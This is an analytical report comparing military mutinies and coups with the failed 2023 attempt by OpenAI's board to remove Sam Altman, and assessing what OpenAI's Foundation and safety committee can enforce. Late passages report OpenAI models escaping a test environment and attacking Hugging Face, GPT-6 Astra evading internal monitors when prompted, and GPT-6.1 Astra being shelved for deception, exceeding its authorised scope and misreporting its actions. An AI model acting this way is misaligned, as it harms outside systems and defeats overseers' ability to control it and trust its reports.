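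Orbach thinks Singh is too quick to dismiss beliefs. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers seized part of the city, and some undecided officers began to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor, whom even the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put them down, and they lost support. Explaining the episode as a coordination game requires both Singh's and Orbach's accounts. The emperor's order mattered because of what soldiers believed about him, and also because every officer could now predict what the others would do. Such shared beliefs change $p$ as well as $v$. A lab's founder or best-known scientist might have a similar effect on undecided staff.

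Orbach also points to Turkey in 2016, where rebels broadcast from a captured television station but still lost because President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone. Singh's explanation, in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, is that plotters must also shut down the stations they are not using. This defends the theory, but plotters would find its advice almost impossible to follow in a country full of smartphones.

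Singh uses the attempted coup of 1967 in Ghana to show the power of messaging, but the case is harder for his argument to explain. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that the plotters controlled the message and still failed when loyal mid-level officers arrested them. Expectations probably determine what undecided people do, but a few people with firm loyalties and the means to act can still decide the outcome before a bandwagon forms.

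Past failures also shape expectations. In the model in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017), officers join a coup only if others do, and a government that has survived one attempt looks strong to all of them. Even very dissatisfied officers may then not join another attempt, because each expects the rest not to. Conversely, if a board has once backed down before its staff, everyone would presumably expect it to back down again.

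### Soldiers ordered against crowds

Political scientists have a good deal of evidence on orders to suppress mass protests, which soldiers often refuse. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, studied 40 crises between 1946 and 2014 in which mostly peaceful crowds demanded that a dictator go, the police could not contain them and the dictator needed the army. The army used large-scale force in 19 cases, stayed in barracks or sided with the protesters in 15, and staged a coup in 6. Only two of the 15 dictators whose army refused to help were still in office a year later, but 12 of the 19 whose armies used force also fell.

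Filling senior posts with men from the dictator's own ethnic group, sect or region seems to have made a crackdown more likely. The army cracked down in 11 of the 17 cases where dictators had done this, compared with 8 of the other 23. Setting up a rival force to watch the army worked less well. The army defended only 12 of the 28 dictators who did so, and Croissant and colleagues suspect that the rivalry caused resentment. Armies with a history of serious abuses also used force more often (14 of 25, compared with 5 of the other 15), perhaps because officers feared punishment under a new government. The groups are small, and the factors overlap.

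The study treats each army as a single actor, so it doesn't show who refuses whom, which is the most relevant question for a lab. Albrecht and Ohl (2016), in *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty*, examined behavior within three armies during the Arab uprisings of 2011. In their adaptation of Hirschman's terms, a soldier can exit by staying in barracks or going abroad, resist by joining the other side, or remain loyal and use force.

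The armies behaved very differently. In Bahrain almost everyone obeyed, which Albrecht and Ohl attribute mainly to commanders who had a stake in the monarchy and could easily watch and punish subordinates in a small country. In Yemen General Ali Mohsen joined the opposition and took whole units with him. His soldiers followed because he paid them directly, according to The Washington Post's *Why some (but not all) Middle East militaries stand by their leaders*. In Syria senior officers stayed loyal while conscripts and junior officers deserted, slowly at first and then in large numbers as the security services lost control of them.

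Albrecht and Ohl downplay the popular explanation that soldiers followed their religious sect, but their account of the Syrian deserters is much better supported than their explanation of why Bahrainis obeyed. The *Online Appendix* lists 114 interviews. The researchers held 72 of them in Jordan, Lebanon and Turkey to study Syria, 15 in Bahrain, and 17 in Yemen, where the interviewees included two serving officers.

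Syrian soldiers needed more than grievances to desert. In *From disaffection to desertion* (2016), Koehler, Ohl and Albrecht found that soldiers already had opinions about whether the risk was worth taking, and that people close to them persuaded them to act. This fits Granovetter's point about friends. In *Going on the run* (2018), Albrecht and Koehler add that fear for their own safety triggered desertion more effectively than moral objections did. In *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (2013), Nepstad argues that even badly treated troops rarely defect if they think the government can survive, and that they judge this partly by its foreign support. Staff at a lab might take similar clues from large investors or a cloud supplier.

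The Syrian army eventually collapsed. Rebels launched an offensive on 27 November 2024 and brought down President Assad in 11 days, after 13 years of stalemate (Belhadj Klaz, 2024, *The Collapse of the Syrian Regime*). In Citizen Digital's *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria*, one conscript near Idlib described a post that should have had nine soldiers but had three, because others had bribed their commanders to let them stay away. Many of the soldiers Assad had on paper had left long before the last battle.

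### The Curragh, Bengal and Algiers

In March 1914 Britain's government was preparing to give Ireland its own parliament, a policy known as Home Rule. Unionists in Ulster had raised a private army to resist it, and ministers wanted troops to guard arms depots in the north. On 20 March General Sir Arthur Paget, the commander in Ireland, told senior officers that those with homes in Ulster could stay away, but that the army would dismiss any others who were unwilling to go. That evening he telegraphed London that Brigadier-General Hubert Gough and 57 officers of the cavalry brigade at the Curragh, a camp south-west of Dublin, preferred dismissal to going north.

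Nobody had yet disobeyed an order. Paget had described a possible order and asked his officers who would refuse it, which in effect polled them and made the result public. The war minister, J. E. B. Seely, gave Gough a written assurance that the government did not intend to use troops to crush political opposition to Home Rule. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, disowned the assurance, and Seely and the head of the army, Sir John French, resigned. But Gough and his officers kept their posts, and the government made no further attempt to use the army against Ulster's unionists.

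Robert Clive defeated a larger threat in Bengal in 1766. As governor for the East India Company, he had cut an allowance that officers regarded as part of their pay. In an 1840 essay on Clive, the historian Thomas Macaulay writes that two hundred English officers agreed to resign on the same day, confident that Clive would never leave the army without commanders. Clive sent to Madras for officers, gave commissions to merchants' agents who would support him, and ordered all the officers who resigned to go to Calcutta at once. The sepoys, the Indian soldiers who made up most of the army, stayed loyal to him. Courts martial dismissed the leaders, and the rest begged to withdraw their resignations.

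In April 1961, French conscripts in Algeria saved their government by refusing to go along with a coup. Retired generals led by Maurice Challe had seized Algiers with a regiment of Foreign Legion paratroopers, hoping to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up French rule in Algeria. On 23 April de Gaulle went on television and radio and forbade every French soldier to carry out the generals' orders. Most of the roughly 400,000 French troops in Algeria were conscripts, and many heard him on transistor radios in their barracks. Large numbers of them refused to cooperate with officers who supported the coup. Challe gave himself up on 26 April.

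### Why Clive held out and Asquith did not

Clive could find replacements. They only had to be good enough to make the officers who had resigned doubt that the army would collapse without them. Those officers also had few other employers within reach and faced a voyage of several months home. Asquith had no comparable supply of cavalry officers, and punishing Gough might have prompted many more resignations. In terms of the invented lab example, Clive made each dismissal do less harm, so he could withstand many more of them. A board that expects its chief executive's allies to walk out would be in a stronger position if it had a successor and several senior engineers ready before it acted. It may not find enough, since few people have run the training of a leading AI model.

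The two cases also differed in which side's leaders were divided. In 1914 the division was within the government's side. Sir Henry Wilson, the director of military operations at the War Office, sympathised with Gough and passed information to the opposition, while Seely and Asquith disagreed in public about what they had promised. Officers could reasonably conclude that the government would not go through with dismissals. In Algeria the division was among the generals, and Henri de Pouilly, the commander at Oran, would not join Challe. If two or three directors reveal doubts about a dismissal, staff will draw the same conclusion as Gough's officers.

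Some of the contrast may come from what the quarrels were about. Clive's officers wanted money, and a man who resigns over pay loses his reason once he sees that resigning will cost him more than he could gain. Gough's officers thought the government was asking them to fight people they agreed with. Three cases are too few to separate this effect from that of replacements or of divided leaders.

De Gaulle's order was easier to enforce than Asquith's because conscripts could obey it by staying where they were. He also reached them by radio rather than through their officers, and each conscript knew that the others had heard the same words. Holding the radio station in Algiers did not help the rebels against a broadcast from France. Paget had given his ultimatum to a handful of senior officers and left them to explain it to everyone else. One of them, Gough, described it to the brigade that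 then refused. A lab's board usually speaks to staff through the chief executive. If it wants to dismiss the chief executive, it needs another way to reach the engineers before they hear the news from him.

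## Why did OpenAI's board fail to remove Sam Altman in 2023?

OpenAI's board announced Sam Altman's dismissal on the company's website on Friday 17 November 2023, in a post that described the board as the governing body for everything the organisation did (OpenAI, 2023). It was the board of OpenAI, Inc., a charity that since 2019 had controlled a profit-making subsidiary that could take investors' money. The board had six members that week. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president and the board's chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent directors who held no shares. They were Adam D'Angelo (chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora), Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur) and Helen Toner (of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology).

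These four voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), a report from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose, and much of the evidence about that week comes from his case. Nobody outside the board had the right to overrule the vote. According to the same report, David Schizer, a law professor and paid expert for Musk, told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners who could replace its directors, and that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

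The only reason the directors gave for removing Altman was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which they said made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no examples. They removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as president, and they made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

### From the vote to the reversal

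Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*) that it was not feasible until several directors had left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct, with screenshots that came mostly or entirely from Murati. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make" the directors' discussions "disappear".

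The four directors signed the dismissal on 16 November (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). They did not warn Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. This seemed to do little harm at first, and Microsoft said that Friday that it "remains committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023). But Brockman announced that he was leaving, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed reports of three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

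Over the weekend the remaining executives pressed the directors to bring Altman back and resign. Sutskever recalls that the executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have led both companies. Sutskever remembers a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, after which the merger was dropped because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. McCauley testified that around the same time directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

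Murati did not defend the decision that had put her in charge. According to text messages that Field describes, by Sunday she had used her new position to rehire Altman, and she told him that D'Angelo knew. That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, and reaffirmed its decision to remove Altman. Murati texted Altman that things looked "directionally very bad" and that she hoped Nadella could help undo the change. Shear did not firmly support the board either. He threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

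Overnight Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft, which had also offered to hire everyone else at OpenAI. On Monday 20 November employees published a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned and reinstated the two men. About 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed when the letter became public, and more than 700 had signed by the end of the day. Field puts the eventual number above 750. Murati's name was first on the letter, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal announced three days earlier, also signed.

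Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to bring Altman back, and by Wednesday 22 November OpenAI had a new board. D'Angelo stayed, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Microsoft had no vote on these changes, but Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he and colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that the Microsoft group vetoed at least two of them, though Nadella described its input as suggestions.

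### What the staff had at stake

In November 2023, many OpenAI employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Shareholders in private companies rarely get a chance to sell. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned.

While Microsoft was considering taking on most of OpenAI's staff that week, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated in a text message that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. The exchange appears in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), a selection from the court evidence. If all of the $25 billion belonged to the roughly 770 people then at OpenAI, they held about $32 million each on average, although senior staff must have had far more than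 recent recruits.

Some people backed Altman for reasons other than money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, signed the letter. According to Sarkari Forms, she later told the jury she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his equity on the Saturday, and that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. His $4 billion in shares gave him an obvious interest in saying so, but he had put those shares at risk by voting to dismiss Altman.

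Microsoft could supply almost everything a departing researcher would need. It had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and built supercomputers for it, so it had the chips and data centres to train and run models. It also had a licence to OpenAI's technology. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, the 2023 agreement covered everything OpenAI developed before or during its term except artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people. So engineers who moved to Microsoft could have continued with much the same technology.

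Nadella knew this position was strong. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports that when he was asked at the trial about OpenAI possibly imploding, he answered that the technology "all just doesn't disappear". He also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a company or joining Google or Musk. But hiring the whole staff would have been expensive, since even Lightcap's lower figure was nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Nadella therefore had good reason to prefer that Altman get his job back, and the offer could help bring that about even if nobody accepted it.

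### Why the board had nothing to threaten them with

This report applies Feaver's theory and Granovetter's model to OpenAI, though neither was made for companies. In the simplified inequality drawn from Feaver, $d \times r \times c > g$, the chance of detection $d$ was 1 because the staff who signed the letter used their own names.

The board had little power to deter employees from defying it, because the chance of punishment $r$ and the loss it would cause an employee $c$ were both close to zero. $r$ was tiny because the company could hardly survive the dismissal of 700 of its 770 employees. $c$ was small because even an engineer who was certain of dismissal had a job waiting under Altman, with the same colleagues and much of the same technology.

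Shares usually make employees more obedient, because those who lose their jobs may forfeit unvested shares, which adds to $c$. At OpenAI, shares instead added to $g$, the gain from disobeying, because staff could see Altman's departure as a greater threat to their value than defying the board. A lab's board that relies on equity to keep staff obedient should expect the same reversal whenever its order would lower the company's value, as an order to cancel a profitable model would.

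The inequality also suggests why Altman's dismissal, itself a punishment, did not hold. Detection had been poor for a long time. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and that she was used to the board knowing little (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). When the directors did fire Altman, he had an offer from one of the richest companies in the world within three days, and his texts to Murati show that he was also prepared to walk away. He was hard to deter because the worst the board could do would leave him almost as well off.

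Mass refusal protects people only if the principal cares about losing them, which complicates this account because some directors seem to have cared less than the staff assumed. Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", and Toner had said openly that destroying the company could serve its mission. Directors who meant this could have kept their seats, since nobody had the power to remove them. When Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors who had voted for the dismissal had not publicly done so. Perhaps the staff's threat worked on D'Angelo, who was already negotiating on Sunday, or perhaps the other two saw that they would achieve nothing if OpenAI's staff all moved to Microsoft. The public testimony does not show which explanation is correct.

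Granovetter's thresholds also help explain how quickly the staff united. Four people left on Friday, about half a per cent of the company. Over the weekend hundreds posted hearts on social media in support of Altman, and many posted the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Posting a heart carried little risk, so even a cautious employee would do it, and each heart gave the others a better idea of how many colleagues they could count on. Signing the letter was then a riskier step, though less risky than resigning. An employee who signed after 500 others took almost no risk, and by Monday evening not signing would have been more conspicuous.

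The promise was also conditional, which made it easier for employees to refuse together, because nobody had to resign first and hope that others followed. The signers all named the same terms and the same destination, and each could see from the published count that the promise had some force. Nobody knows how many would have moved. Campbell and others like her signed to avoid having to move at all.

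Murati's place in the order also mattered. Toner told the court that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and that "she didn't realize that she was the wind". In Granovetter's terms, some people's actions influence their colleagues as much as several people's would. Employees who knew nothing of the memo saw that the chief executive the board itself had chosen opposed the board.

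Most of the 750 employees who signed might have done so without a cascade, regardless of who else had signed, because nearly all employees owned shares and nearly all had the Microsoft offer. To test this, a researcher would need to know when each person signed and what they believed at the time. The gradual build-up from four departures to hundreds of hearts and then to the letter is only weak evidence for a cascade, because the Microsoft offer arrived between the hearts and the letter.

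### Silence, haste or a bad decision

The most popular other explanation at the time was that the board lost because it never explained its decision. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from directors about their reasons. Shear could not get clear answers either, or not soon enough. Meanwhile, Altman and Brockman had a simple story to tell over the phone, and employees heard nothing as persuasive from the board.

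The directors had some reason for saying little. Their best evidence had come from Murati, and Toner described her as "totally uninterested" in telling her team about the part her complaints had played. Murati would not stay as interim CEO unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati was the person who could do that, so each seems to have been waiting for the other to justify the dismissal.

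But knowing the board's reasons was not enough to make someone act on them. Murati had supplied many of the complaints, and her texts show that the directors took her through their case again on Sunday night. Sutskever had written the memo. Both signed the letter the next day. A public explanation might still have helped, because Sutskever gave way out of fear that everyone else would leave, and an explanation might have persuaded some of them to stay.

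Poor preparation explains rather more of the failure. In December 2023 the new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair, and its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without notice to important parties and without letting Altman respond. The summary also said that the board had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever agrees that the board rushed, and he blames inexperience. He said at the trial that the directors had also accepted poor legal advice. He had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way". In his memo he suggested people to interview, but as far as he knows, no director approached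 them.

A more careful board might well have done better. Microsoft initially backed Murati. If the directors had secured her support beforehand, told Nadella before he heard the news and had a statement ready for the staff, Altman might have spent the weekend looking for investors instead of negotiating his return. Clive, in Bengal, sent for replacement officers before he let the mutinous ones go, whereas OpenAI's directors looked for replacement leaders at Anthropic one or two days after the announcement, when they had nothing left to bargain with.

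Preparing for the removal was also risky, because any executive the directors sounded out might warn Altman. Sutskever was convinced that the removal would fail if Altman was warned, and he may have been right. Toner testified that in April 2023 Altman had suggested that D'Angelo leave the board over a conflict of interest that did not meet the directors' own definition of one. She thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse, because D'Angelo had begun to oversee the company more actively. A board in this position has to choose between keeping its plan secret and building support for it. OpenAI's directors chose secrecy without much idea of how badly they would need support.

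The board may also have been wrong to dismiss Altman, and the staff right to undo the decision. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. McCauley's deposition is hard to reconcile with that finding. When a lawyer asked her about a series of incidents, she confirmed that several had counted against Altman. They included his telling colleagues that a safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, and his failure to disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without that board's review. Both accounts could be true if the directors objected less to the products than to what Altman told them about the products. That would still be a safety problem, because the directors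 relied on him for information about safety.

Some of the evidence against Altman was thin. Sutskever conceded that he had believed Murati's reports without checking them, and that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo, one of the models in his memo, had gone through a safety review. The evidence on the other side also calls for caution. OpenAI never released the full WilmerHale report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman Rejoins OpenAI Board of Directors as Investigation into His Ouster* (2024) notes. McCauley doubted that Taylor, who chaired the board that received the report, could be impartial about Altman, though Sutskever had no reason to question Taylor's independence. Altman told the court that he had not tried to deceive the directors and spoke of "misunderstandings".

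Musk's lawsuit did not settle any of this, because the jury did not have to decide whether the board was right to dismiss Altman. On 18 May 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict, and Musk announced that he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge told Musk's lawyers the evidence on timing was substantial enough for her to have dismissed the claims on the spot.

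A bad decision is a poor explanation for the board's defeat. Most of those who signed the letter had never seen the memo, so they could not have weighed its evidence. They objected to how the board had acted and to what would happen to the company. They would probably have raised the same objections even if a court had later found the dismissal fully justified.

The board's lack of enforcement capacity remains the best explanation for its failure, and its silence and haste contributed to that weakness. A good public explanation, a loyal successor and a forewarned investor would each have given the board people who would act on its decision. The directors had none of these, so their authority depended on Murati, and they lost it when she sided with Altman. It is much less certain whether they could have gathered enough support in secret with the share sale a few weeks away.

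### How far the comparison with armies holds

OpenAI's staff broke no law by threatening to leave. California voids most contracts that would stop an employee from joining a competitor, so all 750 could have given notice on Monday and started at Microsoft soon afterwards. A soldier who walked out in the same way would be a deserter. Officers can sometimes resign, as those at the Curragh offered to do, but an army can try a soldier for refusing a lawful order. The directors had no such power over OpenAI's staff. They could withhold salaries, but Microsoft had already promised to pay them.

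OpenAI's staff could also move to Microsoft, which already had a licence to use OpenAI's technology, while soldiers who leave an army rarely have a comparable option. This is probably the largest difference between OpenAI and an army, and it came from OpenAI's contract with Microsoft as much as from the market for engineers. If OpenAI had rented its computers from a supplier with no rights to its technology, the staff could still have left, but they would have had to redo much more of their work.

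Nobody used force or seriously feared it. An OpenAI engineer who stayed loyal to the board risked some awkward months and a fall in the value of her shares, so the near-unanimity of the letter probably reflects what most of the staff wanted, for whatever mixture of reasons, rather than panic about being on the losing side.

The comparison fits the senior staff better. The directors needed the cooperation of Altman's colleagues for his dismissal to last, much as Clinton would have needed the other Joint Chiefs to punish Powell. Instead, they gave Altman's powers to his deputy, who used them to rehire him. Powell's victory was much smaller, since Clinton remained president, while three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman gave up their seats and only D'Angelo stayed. The outcome at OpenAI was closer to a coup than anything Powell achieved, although the staff's methods were closer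 to a strike.

A government needs its army and could never regard the departure of all its soldiers as a success, but a board whose purpose is to keep AI safe might conceivably prefer no lab to a dangerous one, as Toner told the executives. Even against such a board, the staff's threat to leave had force because they would have gone on building similar models at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors had no authority.

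## What can OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee enforce now?

In October 2025, almost two years after the board failed to remove Altman, OpenAI reorganised on terms it had negotiated with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business it controls became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's original plan, from December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control and left it to run charitable projects. The attorneys general pressed OpenAI to change that plan. They could do so because they supervise charities on behalf of the people those charities are meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

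### The terms of October 2025

When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

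The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, called Class N, rather than from its 26 per cent stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, for as long as the Foundation holds those shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission or to sell its main assets.

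Other shareholders have one way to act against the directors. As Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out, two-thirds of the shareholders' votes can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. With the stakes held at closing and one vote per share, the Foundation could cast its 26 per cent against a removal. Its opponents would then need about 90 per cent of the other votes, so Microsoft could block the removal by not voting. The threat is weak for now, but each new issue of shares to investors reduces the Foundation's percentage stake.

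The Safety and Security Committee stayed with the nonprofit. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even for a model that falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he may attend all meetings of its board and board committees, and he receives whatever safety information its directors receive.

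Some of the promises are less binding. The company has to publish the OpenAI Charter, which commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Not For Private Gain notes that this commitment would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

California can take disputes over its agreement with OpenAI to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its exclusive right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to study such a proposal at OpenAI's expense. Foundation board members must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year,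 and the company's senior managers must be available every quarter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same conditions, including advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

### An order to halt a release

Before the committee can stop a model that the chief executive wants to ship, it has to learn that something is wrong, and most of what it knows will come from the company. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company "may" consult outside experts but does not have to. Kolter's right to information helps only if the company's directors are well informed, and Toner's experience with ChatGPT suggests that they may not be.

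A little-noticed clause in California's agreement with OpenAI requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. The board could use this clause to give the safety committee its own testers. Not For Private Gain argues that the committee needs full-time staff and outside consultants because part-time directors can't realistically oversee thousands of employees.

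The committee clearly has legal power over releases, but its power over training and over models that only OpenAI's staff use is less clear. Its approval right covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", which could well include a training run, but releases are the only thing the agreement explicitly says it can halt. A September 2024 board resolution describes the committee's powers more fully, but it was still unpublished when Not For Private Gain wrote in November 2025. The uncertainty about unreleased models matters because they can also do harm. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

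To carry out its order, the committee depends on the managers and engineers who were preparing the launch. OpenAI could change this fairly easily. The framework's protections for the weights of unreleased models include approval by several people. If one of those people worked for the committee, the company would need the committee's cooperation to put a new model on its public servers, and an order to halt would no longer depend on management's willingness to comply.

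If management ignored the order, Kolter could go to the Foundation's board, which can replace the company's directors at any time, and the new directors could dismiss the chief executive. The Foundation is unlikely to use this severe punishment, because all eight of its directors except Kolter, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, according to OpenAI's page on its structure. Those seven could give the order themselves as company directors if they agreed with the committee, and they would be very unlikely to remove themselves if they disagreed.

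Punishing the company has also become more expensive for the Foundation. A dispute that cut the company's value by 10 per cent would cost the Foundation about $13 billion on the October 2025 figures, roughly half of the $25 billion it has pledged to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks. The Foundation's stake in 2023 was reportedly about 2 per cent. Directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests on safety questions, but Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation's stake, and so its philanthropy, grows as the company succeeds. A conscientious director could therefore persuade herself that protecting the share price serves the mission. Not For Private Gain raises a similar concern about the warrant, which rewards fast growth.

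Staff could also still leave. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology runs through 2032, according to Fortune (2025), and would no longer end if OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence, as it would have under the terms in 2023. But an order to hold back one model would probably not provoke a mass departure, because it threatens the staff's shares and plans much less than Altman's removal did. Managers who disliked the order would be more likely to delay or to interpret it narrowly.

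As in 2023, nobody outside the nonprofit can remove its directors, but the safety committee is less secure than the board it belongs to. The board can reduce the committee's powers if it gives California advance notice. The agreement also lets the board alone decide whether to give up the Class N shares.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" when the restructuring went through. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman was an attempt to do so, though the way it ended hardly refutes him. OpenAI held back its own work twice in 2026, which might look like better evidence against him.

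In the earlier case, the company, not the Foundation, announced a pause in training. OpenAI said on 18 August that it was pausing some work on models after finding that Astra, its next model, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). The pause covered the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and followed an incident in which an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026)).

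OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level none of the company's models had reached before. OpenAI found Astra better behaved than its predecessor but harder to monitor, and sometimes able to evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try. The overview describes safeguards and test results but does not mention the committee. A Chinese news item, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), reports that the committee has the final say on new models, including Astra, and that Kolter had made no public comment on the recent security incidents. If the committee did vote, it allowed the release of a model rated "Critical" and may have been right to do so, but the public has no record of its reasons.

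On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the follow-up model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had found a high level of deception, and the model tended to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala (2026), *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

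The public evidence suggests that management made this decision. A manager explained it by citing the company's own tests and standards, and neither OpenAI nor Jain is known to have credited the committee. The committee could still have influenced the decision, because managers who expect a veto may withdraw a model first. A strong veto can therefore go unused for years, and outsiders can't distinguish it from one that nobody takes seriously. Minutes showing that the committee had seen the results and given its view before 28 September would help them do so. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general in 2025 to require such records for important decisions.

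Shelving GPT-6.1 was also a fairly easy decision. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before, so it still had a leading model to sell, and it published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next version on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes give up a launch for safety reasons, but because nobody seems to have resisted, it doesn't show much about the committee's power to enforce its orders. At least in public, the committee has not yet faced a chief executive who insists on launching a model while a rival is about to ship a better one.

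### Who tells the committee about danger

The catastrophic-risk team that the OECD's incident monitor recorded as dissolved was OpenAI's Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin that the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

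The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Constantin notes that nobody disputes the arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are each responsible for one kind of risk. Constantin's original article concluded that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. If OpenAI's description is right, Jain has that overview, and much of what the committee hears about catastrophic risk probably passes through her. That might work well, and her handling of GPT-6.1 counts in her favour. But the committee would then depend heavily on the candour of one executive who reports to the people it is supposed to check. It would be safer if the research leaders could also go to Kolter directly, although some may be wary of this after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

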